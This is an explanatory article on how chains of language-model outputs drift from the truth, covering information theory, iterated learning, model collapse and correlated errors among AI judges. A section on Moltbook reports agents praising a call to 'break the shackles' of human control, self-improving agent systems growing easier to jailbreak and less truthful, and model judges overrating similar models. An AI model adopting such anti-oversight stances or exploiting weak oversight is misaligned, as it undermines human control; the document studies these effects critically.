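# How chains of language-model outputs drift from the truth without external grounding

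## What a closed chain of model outputs is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People increasingly give these programs text written by other language models. For example, one model might summarise a long document and a second might draft a letter from the summary, or a company might train a new model on web pages, some of which came from older models. A *chain* is a sequence of such steps in which each model's input includes text that a model produced at an earlier step. When nothing new enters along the way, the last output depends on the facts only through the starting text and what the models learned in training. Later outputs can then become less accurate while remaining fluent and consistent with earlier ones.

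### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate the process with the words "So long and thanks for". These words are the *context*, the text the model has to work from. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word: 0.44 to "all" in their example, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your". The program then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, a step known as *sampling*. Suppose it picks "all". The program adds "all" to the context and computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which "the" now has 0.77 and "your" 0.17. It picks again, and goes on until it picks a special marker that ends the response. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

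Because of the random pick, the same question can get different answers. The loop also makes the model's own words part of its input. Once "all" is in the context, the next prediction depends on it just as it depends on the words the user typed, whether or not "all" was a good choice. A single answer is therefore already a small chain, in which each step adds one token. The chains that matter for drift have larger steps, each producing a whole summary, answer or training set.

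The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin use the example question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" A well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because people have written the answer many times in its training text. Where the text is sparse or mistaken, the most probable continuation may not be true, even though it reads just as well.

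### Two routes back: context and weights

Text that a model has produced can reach a later step through the context or through the weights.

The context route is the simpler of the two. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory and contains no such figure. An author can catch a mistake like this at once, but somebody else might have pasted the summary into a new chat and asked for a newsletter item. The 27% would then have entered the second model's context alongside whatever in the summary was true.

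The same thing happens automatically when several models work together. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, writes the step out for a group of *agents*, here meaning models that exchange messages over several rounds. In round *t*, agent *i* produces

*yᵢ*(*t*) = *f*(*x*, *Cᵢ*(*t*), *θᵢ*),

where *x* is the original question, *θᵢ* stands for the agent's weights and *Cᵢ*(*t*) is its context, which consists of what its neighbours wrote in round *t* − 1. The question and the weights stay the same from round to round, so only the context can carry a change forward.

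On the weights route, the text becomes training material. For example, a dog-walking business has a chatbot write its home page, a crawler collects the page, and a developer includes it in the training set of a later model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrects for the detection software's errors. The crawlable web is a main source of training text, but the 24% figure does not measure how much of a training set is model-written, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, and because developers filter what they collect.

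Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give a minimal formula for the training data at round *t*:

*D*(*t*) = (1 − *λ*) *D*₀ + *λ* *p*(*t*).

Here *D*₀ is text from people, *p*(*t*) is text from the current model, and *λ* is the proportion of model text in the mix, which can change from round to round. At *λ* = 0 the next model trains only on human text, and at *λ* = 1 it trains only on the current model's text. For the web as a whole, *λ* is somewhere between 0 and 1.

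How long an error lasts depends on whether it is in the model's context or its weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from its context is gone when the conversation ends, because the weights have not changed. An error in the weights is present in every user's later conversations until further training removes it. In *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) use "hallucination diffusion" for an early error spreading through later reasoning, and "hallucination consolidation" for training on a model's own output that stores the error in its weights. An error made in a conversation can also reach the weights later. If somebody had posted the poetry summary on a website, the invented 27% could have ended up in a training set.

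Feeding a model's outputs back into it can help. Han and colleagues, whose paper only reviews earlier experiments, cite Self-Instruct, a method in which a model expanded 175 seed tasks into about 52,000 instructions for use in training. The method raised scores on a test of instruction following by 33 percentage points. They also cite evidence that models trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve and sometimes get worse. They argue that such loops become reliable when at least one step depends on something outside the model. That seems plausible, although Self-Instruct fits this explanation only loosely, and learning to follow instructions is different from getting facts right.

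### Closed chains and external signals

An *external signal* is information that depends on the world or on a fixed rule, not on the models' own outputs, such as a thermometer reading or the result of running a program. A *closed chain* is a chain that receives no data, measurement, test result or human judgement from outside the models after it starts. *Grounding* is an output's dependence on external signals.

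Whether a sentence is grounded depends on how it was produced, which the sentence itself may not show. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), a philosophical paper, uses the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory can produce that sentence from a calibrated instrument, and a different amount of lead would then have led to a different number. A language model with no access to the sample can produce the same sentence because numbers of that size are common in laboratory reports. Even if the model's sentence is true, the lead in the sample had no part in producing it.

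A closed chain still starts with a lot of information about the world. Reynolds distinguishes between what a model inherits and live contact with the facts. Human text reflects past measurement, argument and correction, and training can preserve some of that. This is why a model with no search tool can still name the author of *The Origin of Species*. But it cannot respond to something that happened after its training ended unless it gets the information some other way.

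*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, draws the boundary differently. It defines a closed system as one with no inputs and no outputs, in which an agent learns from feedback that the system itself generates. Its worked example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs, with a proof checker inside the system. Because a proof check follows a fixed rule, it counts as an external signal under the definition given above, so this example is not a closed chain. The difference matters for the paper's main claim that a closed system can improve far beyond its initial data if its feedback is good enough and its data stay broad enough. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting good feedback.

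Few chains in practical use are completely closed. It is more useful to ask what gets in, and which errors it could reveal.

A user's question gives the model a request and perhaps a few facts about the situation, but no check on its answer. If the user later points out a mistake, that correction is an external signal because it is a human judgement. But as Reynolds observes, a correction in an ordinary chat fixes that conversation without changing the model's weights, so the next user may well get the same mistake.

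A retrieved page gives a model a record of the world as it was when someone wrote the page. That record can settle who wrote a book or supply a date missing from the training text. Reynolds lists several ways retrieval can run normally and still return nothing useful: the index may be out of date, the software may cut a passage in half, or it may find a passage that resembles the question only in wording. A model may also have written the page. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in 2025, began from a copy of Wikipedia and uses a language model to generate additions. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the site had stopped accepting updates in April and that its page on SpaceX did not include the company's stock market launch of 12 June. A model that retrieved this page would appear to have an outside source, but it would be relying on out-of-date text written partly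 by a model.

A test run gives the chain narrower but usually more reliable outside information. When a computer executes a program the model wrote, any error message depends on what the program did, not on how convincing the code looked. But the run checks only what the tests cover. If the same model wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program, in which case the program will pass.

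Asking the model the same question twenty times adds no outside information. The answers may differ, and comparing them can be useful, but they all come from the same weights and context.

### Consistency, accuracy and drift

*Consistency* is the agreement of outputs with one another, whether within one text, across repeated samples from one model, or across several models. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, likewise treats it as a relation among a model's behaviours. *Accuracy* is the agreement of outputs with the facts or with the correct answer. Anyone with the outputs can measure their consistency, but measuring accuracy also requires the correct answer, which a closed chain cannot obtain.

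The table below shows the four combinations for the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" The first answer in each row goes to the user, and the other four are further samples. The answers are invented, since a current model would almost certainly answer Darwin every time. The last column contains real data from an experiment on harder questions.

| Combination | Answer to the user | Four further samples | Share of cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment |
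|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Darwin | Darwin, Darwin, Darwin, Darwin | 84.5% |
| Inconsistent and right | Darwin | Wallace, Darwin, Huxley, Darwin | 6.8% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | Wallace | Darwin, Huxley, Lyell, Wallace | 3.5% |
| Consistent and wrong | Wallace | Wallace, Wallace, Wallace, Wallace | 5.2% |

For that experiment, described in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put finance questions to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, mostly from professional examinations with known answers. They varied each question, such as by paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and scored how far the answers agreed from 0 to 1, counting 0.8 or more as consistent. By their counts, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, against about a third of the inconsistent ones, so consistency was informative. But the models were consistent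 so often that 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent. Someone who looked only at agreement would have accepted those errors as reliable. The proportions could well differ in other subjects.

*Drift* is a change along a chain that moves the content away from the source or from the truth. Other authors use the word differently. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures how far a model's writing departs from human language, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. A model could drift far in that sense, into odd or unreadable wording, and still reach correct answers. Jamshidi's "reasoning drift" is the distance in meaning between an agent's latest output and its previous one. It falls towards zero as the agent settles on an answer, even a false one, so a group of agents can score very low on this measure after moving well away from the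 truth.

Outputs along a chain can lose information, spread an error, or converge on one answer. Loss of information over repeated rounds of training is central to model collapse, and convergence can occur whenever several agents discuss a question among themselves.

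## What a closed chain can and cannot learn about the world

A closed chain cannot gain information about the world that its starting text and models did not already contain. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. The theorem holds for any model and any training method, but it does not imply that a closed chain must get worse.

### The data processing inequality

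*Mutual information*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures in bits how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *X* is the result of a fair coin toss, a note of the result that is always right carries one bit about it. A note that is right 95% of the time carries about 0.71 bits, and a note by somebody who never saw the coin carries none.

Now suppose a second person copies the note, also without having seen the coin. The copyist may reproduce the note or garble it, but the copy cannot be a better guide to the coin than the note was. In general, if the next output depends on *X* only through the current one, then

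*I*(*X*; next) ≤ *I*(*X*; current).

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that trains on its own output. Let *P*ₜ be the model's weights in round *t*, and let *X* be the capability that the training aims at. The model generates training data *Q*ₜ, and a training procedure then turns *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ into the next weights, *P*ₜ₊₁. The paper assumes that neither generation nor training uses any signal about *X* beyond what *P*ₜ contains, and that any random choices in the process are unrelated to *X*. The data then contain only information from the weights, plus noise, so *I*(*X*; *Q*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*X*; *P*ₜ). Combining the data with the weights adds no information about *X*, so *I*(*X*; *P*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *P*ₜ). An external signal, such as a set of correct answers, breaks the assumption and can increase the model's information about *X*.

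In a chain that runs through contexts, the "current" side of the inequality has to include the models' weights as well as the text. Suppose a summary of a book about evolution leaves out who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The next model may restore Darwin's name from its weights. The new text then contains something the previous text did not, which is consistent with the inequality because the name was already in the weights. But if the first summary omits a detail that appeared only in the original document, such as how many people came to a particular poetry workshop, later models can only guess it.

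### A true statement passed along a chain

A small example shows how information can run out. Suppose each step of a chain rewrites one statement. A true version turns false with probability 0.05, and a false version turns true with probability 0.01. (These numbers are invented. Errors are more likely than repairs here because there are usually many ways to get a statement wrong and few to get it right.) If *pₙ* is the probability that the statement is true after *n* steps, then

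*pₙ*₊₁ = 0.95 *pₙ* + 0.01 (1 − *pₙ*) = 0.01 + 0.94 *pₙ*.

For a statement that starts out true, the solution is

*pₙ* = 1/6 + (5/6)(0.94ⁿ).

The table compares this with a statement that starts out false. The last column gives the mutual information between the first version and the latest one, assuming the first was equally likely to be true or false.

| Steps | Chance it is true, if it started true | Chance it is true, if it started false | Information about the first version (bits) |
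|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 | less than 0.0001 |

After 50 steps, it hardly matters whether the original statement was true. Both columns approach 1/6, which depends only on the model's two error rates. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the general formula for two states. The long-run chance of truth is the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, here 0.01/0.06. At each step, the influence of the starting point is multiplied by one minus that sum, here 0.94.

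If the two rates were swapped, the long-run chance would be 5/6, and a statement that began false would probably end up true. That might happen with a well-known fact, where the model's weights make the correct version much more likely. The chain would become more accurate on that point while losing all trace of the message it started with. If a chain never repairs errors, falsehood is what Griffiths and Kalish call a "sink", a state that the chain can enter but never leave, and every statement eventually becomes false.

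In real chains, error rates vary between statements and from one step to the next. But the example still shows why a long chain may reveal more about the model than about the source.

### Iterated learning and the prior

Griffiths and Kalish studied how human languages change. In *iterated learning*, each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data for the next learner. Their main result assumes that learners follow Bayes' rule and share the same *prior*, *p*(*h*), the probability of each hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. After seeing data *d*, each learner updates to the *posterior*, *p*(*h* | *d*), samples a hypothesis from it, and uses that hypothesis to generate the next data. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner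 saw.

To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The data this learner produces then have exactly the distribution that the next learner expected before seeing anything, *p*(*d*). Averaging the next learner's posterior over those data gives

Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The next learner's hypothesis is therefore also a draw from the prior, and so on down the chain. For a chain that starts somewhere else to get there, it must be possible to move from any hypothesis to any other, perhaps over several steps. This condition excludes sinks.

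Giving each learner more data slows the convergence but does not change the end point. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, simulated this with 260 toy languages, four of which built words systematically from parts. The prior gave those four languages half of the probability. When each learner saw only one example, the chain moved quickly between languages. With ten examples per learner, a single language could dominate for hundreds of generations. In both cases, each language appeared about as often in the long run as the prior implied. When the four systematic languages had a combined prior probability of only 1%, they did not emerge.

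The result also depends on learners picking hypotheses at random from the posterior. The 2007 paper shows that if each learner instead picks the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount of data passed along as well as on the prior.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) assumed that language models behave roughly like these learners and used iterated learning to estimate the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the model's answer to use in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. By their estimate, the lifespan chains settled after about two steps, while chains about films' box-office takings took about eleven. The resulting distributions resembled those from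 earlier experiments with people, although much of that comparison was visual.

In the coin task, GPT-4 received the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program used the predicted proportion of heads as the coin's bias and simulated ten new tosses for the next step. Over time, the chains moved towards coins that almost always land heads or almost always land tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this tendency as GPT-4's prior, and people's answers show a similar pattern.

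Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no such belief could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model always predicts the proportion of heads it was just shown, so that 7 heads in 10 leads it to predict 70 in 100. The simulated tosses still vary, so the next run might give 8 heads, or 5. Eventually a run gives ten heads or none. The model then predicts 100 or 0, and every later run gives the same result. The average number of heads across many chains does not change, so a chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 has a 70% chance of ending at "always heads" and a 30% chance of ending at "always tails", neither of which describes the original coin well.

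One way to test this is to start chains from different points and see whether they end in the same distribution. Chains from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini did not, and their dependence on the starting point matched the calculation above. For each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, the chains ended in the same distribution from every start. The two Claude models favoured roughly fair coins, while Llama favoured tails. GPT-4o almost always ended at "always heads", apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. On the lifespan task, every model that Cui and Yu tested converged to similar answers from different starts.

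So the same model can satisfy the sampling assumption on one task and violate it on another. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 used in the earlier study, so that version's coin results could reflect either a prior or the procedure. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well behave differently.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran iterated learning by training the small open models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, they trained the original base model on 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written, so every learner began with the same tendencies, as in the theory. They measured, among other things, how far sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. In chains that began with ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by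 the tenth. In chains that began with artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two sets of chains ended close together despite their different starting texts, which fits convergence to a shared prior. However, this is one measure over ten generations, and it concerns the form of sentences rather than their truth.

The structure held up better when a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best 70% of passages in each generation. Keeping a random 70% did not have this effect. No measurement or human judgement entered through the larger model, so the chain remained closed, but it could now also draw on the larger model's weights.

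### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality sets an upper limit on information but does not give a rate of loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not determine what state the model ends up in. The loss could even be zero. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) considers a model that learns only to imitate its predecessor. With unlimited data and perfect training, the best possible successor is an exact copy, so the model neither improves nor gets worse.

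Calculating how fast a chain loses variety requires assumptions about what happens at each step. Zenil and colleagues calculate the rate for the case where each generation adopts the frequencies in a sample of size *N* from the previous one. If variety means the chance that two random draws differ, each step removes on average a fraction 1/*N* of what remains. In the coin task, a model that always projects the observed share of heads forward fits this case with *N* = 10, so its chains lose on average a tenth of their remaining variety per step.

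Information is also different from accuracy. If a model answers every yes-or-no question wrongly, its accuracy is 0%, but its answers still carry full information about the truth. Anyone who knew they were always wrong could reverse them and reach 100% accuracy without any new facts.

A more realistic case is knowledge that a model has but cannot easily use. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. If the list has eight positions, the full list gives three bits of information about where the 1 is. A reader with time to check only four positions learns two bits on average, and can learn the rest by checking more of the same list. Similarly, a model may get a multiplication wrong when it answers at once and right when it writes out the steps. Training on its own worked answers could make the correct result more common. This may explain how Wang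 and colleagues raised the average score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 42.6 to 53.6 on seven mathematics tests without giving it correct answers.

Human-written questions count as outside input even when nobody supplies the answers. A model can infer from "Why did the bridge close in March?" that a bridge closed in March. It can also learn from a set of examination questions which problems people consider worth solving. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues took mathematics questions from public collections, left out the answers, and trained the model on the questions most like those it had been getting wrong. The average score rose by another 2.1 points. The score does not show whether the new questions supplied information or gave the model useful practice with what it already knew.

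An external signal does not guarantee improvement either. In another of their experiments, a program compared the model's answers with known correct ones, so the loop was not closed. Accuracy on held-out problems still fell from a peak of 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% by round 15. The data processing inequality cannot explain that fall because it assumes a closed loop.

### Must isolated agent societies become unsafe?

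Several of the same researchers made a much stronger claim earlier in the year. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time. The paper uses "safe" to cover factual accuracy as well as ethical behaviour, and represents safety as an ideal distribution of outputs, *π*\*.

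The argument starts from the same inequality. If the society gets no information about *π*\* from outside, the information its models hold about *π*\* cannot increase. It could still stay constant, but the paper argues that limited sampling makes it decline. Suppose each round of training uses 10,000 outputs and some kind of safe behaviour makes up one output in 10,000. There is then about a 37% chance that the behaviour does not appear in the training data. For example, agents that only set each other mathematics problems may never produce an example of refusing to help a poisoner. The paper assumes that behaviour missing from the data, along with anything similar to it, tends to become less likely after training.

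A model could plausibly lose a safety habit this way, but that is an assumption about training and does not follow from the inequality. The formal conclusion also applies only if parts of the safe behaviour become that rare during training. A society might prevent this by regularly generating examples of the behaviour it needs to keep. The mathematics therefore describes conditions under which safety would decline, which is weaker than the paper's claim of impossibility.

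Wang and colleagues take their first evidence from Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026 and on which AI agents post, comment and vote. They describe agents joining an invented lobster religion called Crustafarianism, praising a call to "break the shackles" of human control, and repeatedly posting the same bland compliment. These selected cases show that such exchanges happened, but not how common they were or whether they became more common over time. The religion may also have been a joke or role-play, as the paper says a human reader would assume.

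In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) converted each post across the site into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared posts from different days. The average content settled within days and then barely changed, but individual posts remained quite different from one another. Each post's similarity to the ten posts most like it rose for about three days and then levelled off, and new phrases kept appearing as old ones dropped out.

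Li and colleagues also tested whether agents influenced one another. After an agent commented on a post, its next posts were no closer in meaning to that post than chance would predict. Agents also did not move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them more votes. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents steadily pull one another into a single shared delusion.

The study measured similarity, so it does not show that Moltbook stayed safe or accurate. A site could steadily publish varied false claims. The study also covers only the site's early period, because it appeared on 19 February 2026.

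Moltbook is a poor test of a theory about isolated societies. People set up the agents and can give them instructions, and new agents kept arriving with new prompts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) lists human influence on the agents as a separate research topic. The theory also concerns models that train on their own output, whereas posting on Moltbook does not retrain the underlying models. Long chains are rare there too. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the median agent had made only four contributions and that most exchanges stayed close to the original post.

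The more relevant evidence in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* comes from a smaller experiment, in which Wang and colleagues built two self-improving systems with the open model Qwen3-8B and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, agents set and answered questions, and training updated their weights. In the other, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in a shared memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and both scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the trained system, the average harmfulness of responses to such attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The shared-memory system lost its resistance to attacks more slowly but became less truthful faster, perhaps because the summaries reinforced factual errors. The experiment used only one small model, whose responses were already quite harmful at the start. It also had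 no comparison system that received outside data, so it does not show how much of the decline came from isolation and how much from 20 rounds of further training or accumulated memory.

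## When agreement between outputs is evidence of accuracy

If five people separately add up a long column of figures and four of them get 1,482, the total is probably 1,482. There are many ways to make a mistake, so four people working independently would rarely arrive at the same wrong number. The same reasoning applies to language models if each output is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer, and if the errors are largely independent. Current models meet the first condition on many kinds of question, but their errors are far from independent, even when the models come from different companies.

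### Five answers to a yes-or-no question

Suppose each of five answers to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6, and the errors are independent. A *majority vote*, which takes the most frequent answer, is right when at least three of the five are right. The probability of that is

10 (0.6³)(0.4²) + 5 (0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Unanimity is stronger evidence. All five answers are right with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 and all five are wrong with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010. So when all five agree, they are right with probability 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010) ≈ 0.88. A majority is also more likely to be right when there are more answers, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. This is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, published in 1785.

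The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| The five answers | Majority is right | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each right with probability 0.6, errors independent | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Same, but on a random half of questions all five copy one answer | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Same, but all five always copy one answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest | 0.58 | 0.78 |
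| Each right with probability 0.4, errors independent | 0.32 | 0.12 |

When outputs are copied from one another half the time, voting loses about half of its benefit, but unanimity loses nearly all of the extra confidence it would otherwise justify. This is because most unanimous results then come from copying, and a copied answer is no more reliable than a single one.

The row with easy and hard questions is closest to what happens when one model answers the same question several times. Its average accuracy is still 0.6. On the easy half, five samples almost always produce a correct majority, but on the hard half the majority is right only 16% of the time, so voting does slightly worse overall than taking a single answer. Unanimity is more common on the easy questions, so agreement can help identify which answers to trust even where voting does not improve accuracy.

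With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, enough samples will almost always put the right one first. If a single wrong option attracts 45%, enough samples will almost always put that one first. (Researchers also use majority votes as the standard comparison for debates among agents, and some training methods reward a model for matching the majority.)

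Errors also stop being independent once a model generates one output with another in its context. Jamshidi points out that agents exchanging messages may treat one another's agreement as evidence while they converge on a false claim.

### The effective number of opinions

To measure dependence, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *error correlation*, *r*, is the correlation between two such scores across many questions. It is 0 when a mistake by one model is no guide to whether the other is also mistaken, and 1 when they are always wrong together. Averaging *N* independent scores divides their variance by *N*. If every pair has correlation *r*, averaging divides it only by

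*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*).

This is the *effective number* of independent opinions. Five answers with *r* = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding answers raises the effective number towards 1/*r* but never past it, so at *r* = 0.5 even a thousand answers count as fewer than two.

The effective number describes how much noise averaging removes, not how accurate a vote is. In the example with easy and hard questions, *r* is 0.375, so five samples count as two, yet the vote is less accurate than one sample.

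*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes.

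The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli's simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing the majority with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since someone without the correct answers would not know which model was best.

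All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right, compared with 63.1% of the majority answers on the other pairs. As in Zhang and colleagues' finance experiment, agreement was evidence of accuracy but left plenty of errors. All nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs. If they had judged independently, the expected number would have been less than one.

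Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about. But ambiguity does not seem to explain most of the correlation. On the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number rose only to 2.7. On RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers in which models choose the better of two responses, it was 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step about the sentence pairs raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have counted as four to six independent opinions on the sentence tasks.

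Forecasts appear to be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three forecasts count as about 1.2 independent forecasts. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, although that range comes from other research on different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an event with a true probability of 90% doesn't happen, every good forecaster will have a large error in the same direction.

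### Shared mistakes across companies

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Averaged across pairs of models, when both models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random picking among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% for random picking.

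These percentages are not values of *r*, because they do not measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions. They also do not show why models choose the same wrong option. The models may have learned the same mistake from similar training text, the question may contain an especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong.

Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models shared more errors with one another. One plausible reason is that accurate models no longer make the mistakes that differ from model to model, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions that mislead all of them. If so, better models would make fewer errors overall, but comparing their answers would reveal a smaller proportion of those errors.

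Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look similar. Their measure corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

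The agreement score uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean they agree more. Among popular leading models at the time, scores rose with capability.

This similarity affects how one model judges another. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because capable judges tend to resemble accurate models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were weaker, between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from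 Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Shared mistakes alone can inflate marks. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and none of the other 20. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of those 20, the judge will mark 72 answers correct, although only 60 are. Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. It mainly benefited models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company.

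An obvious remedy is to choose a judge from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, in five families. They looked at *false agreement*, where two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability of false agreement is

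*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. So a more accurate checker can be a better choice than a more different one. Kohli's results also support this, since the three most correlated pairs in that panel each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation,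 at 0.60.

### A model that judges its own work

A model reviewing its own answer uses the same weights that produced the answer, so it is likely to repeat the misunderstanding behind any error. The review can still help, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying them together.

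A review raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its review corrects 20% of the wrong answers but changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. The corrections add four percentage points and the new errors remove four, so accuracy stays at 80%. If 95% of the model's first answers were right, a review with the same rates would lower accuracy by almost four points.

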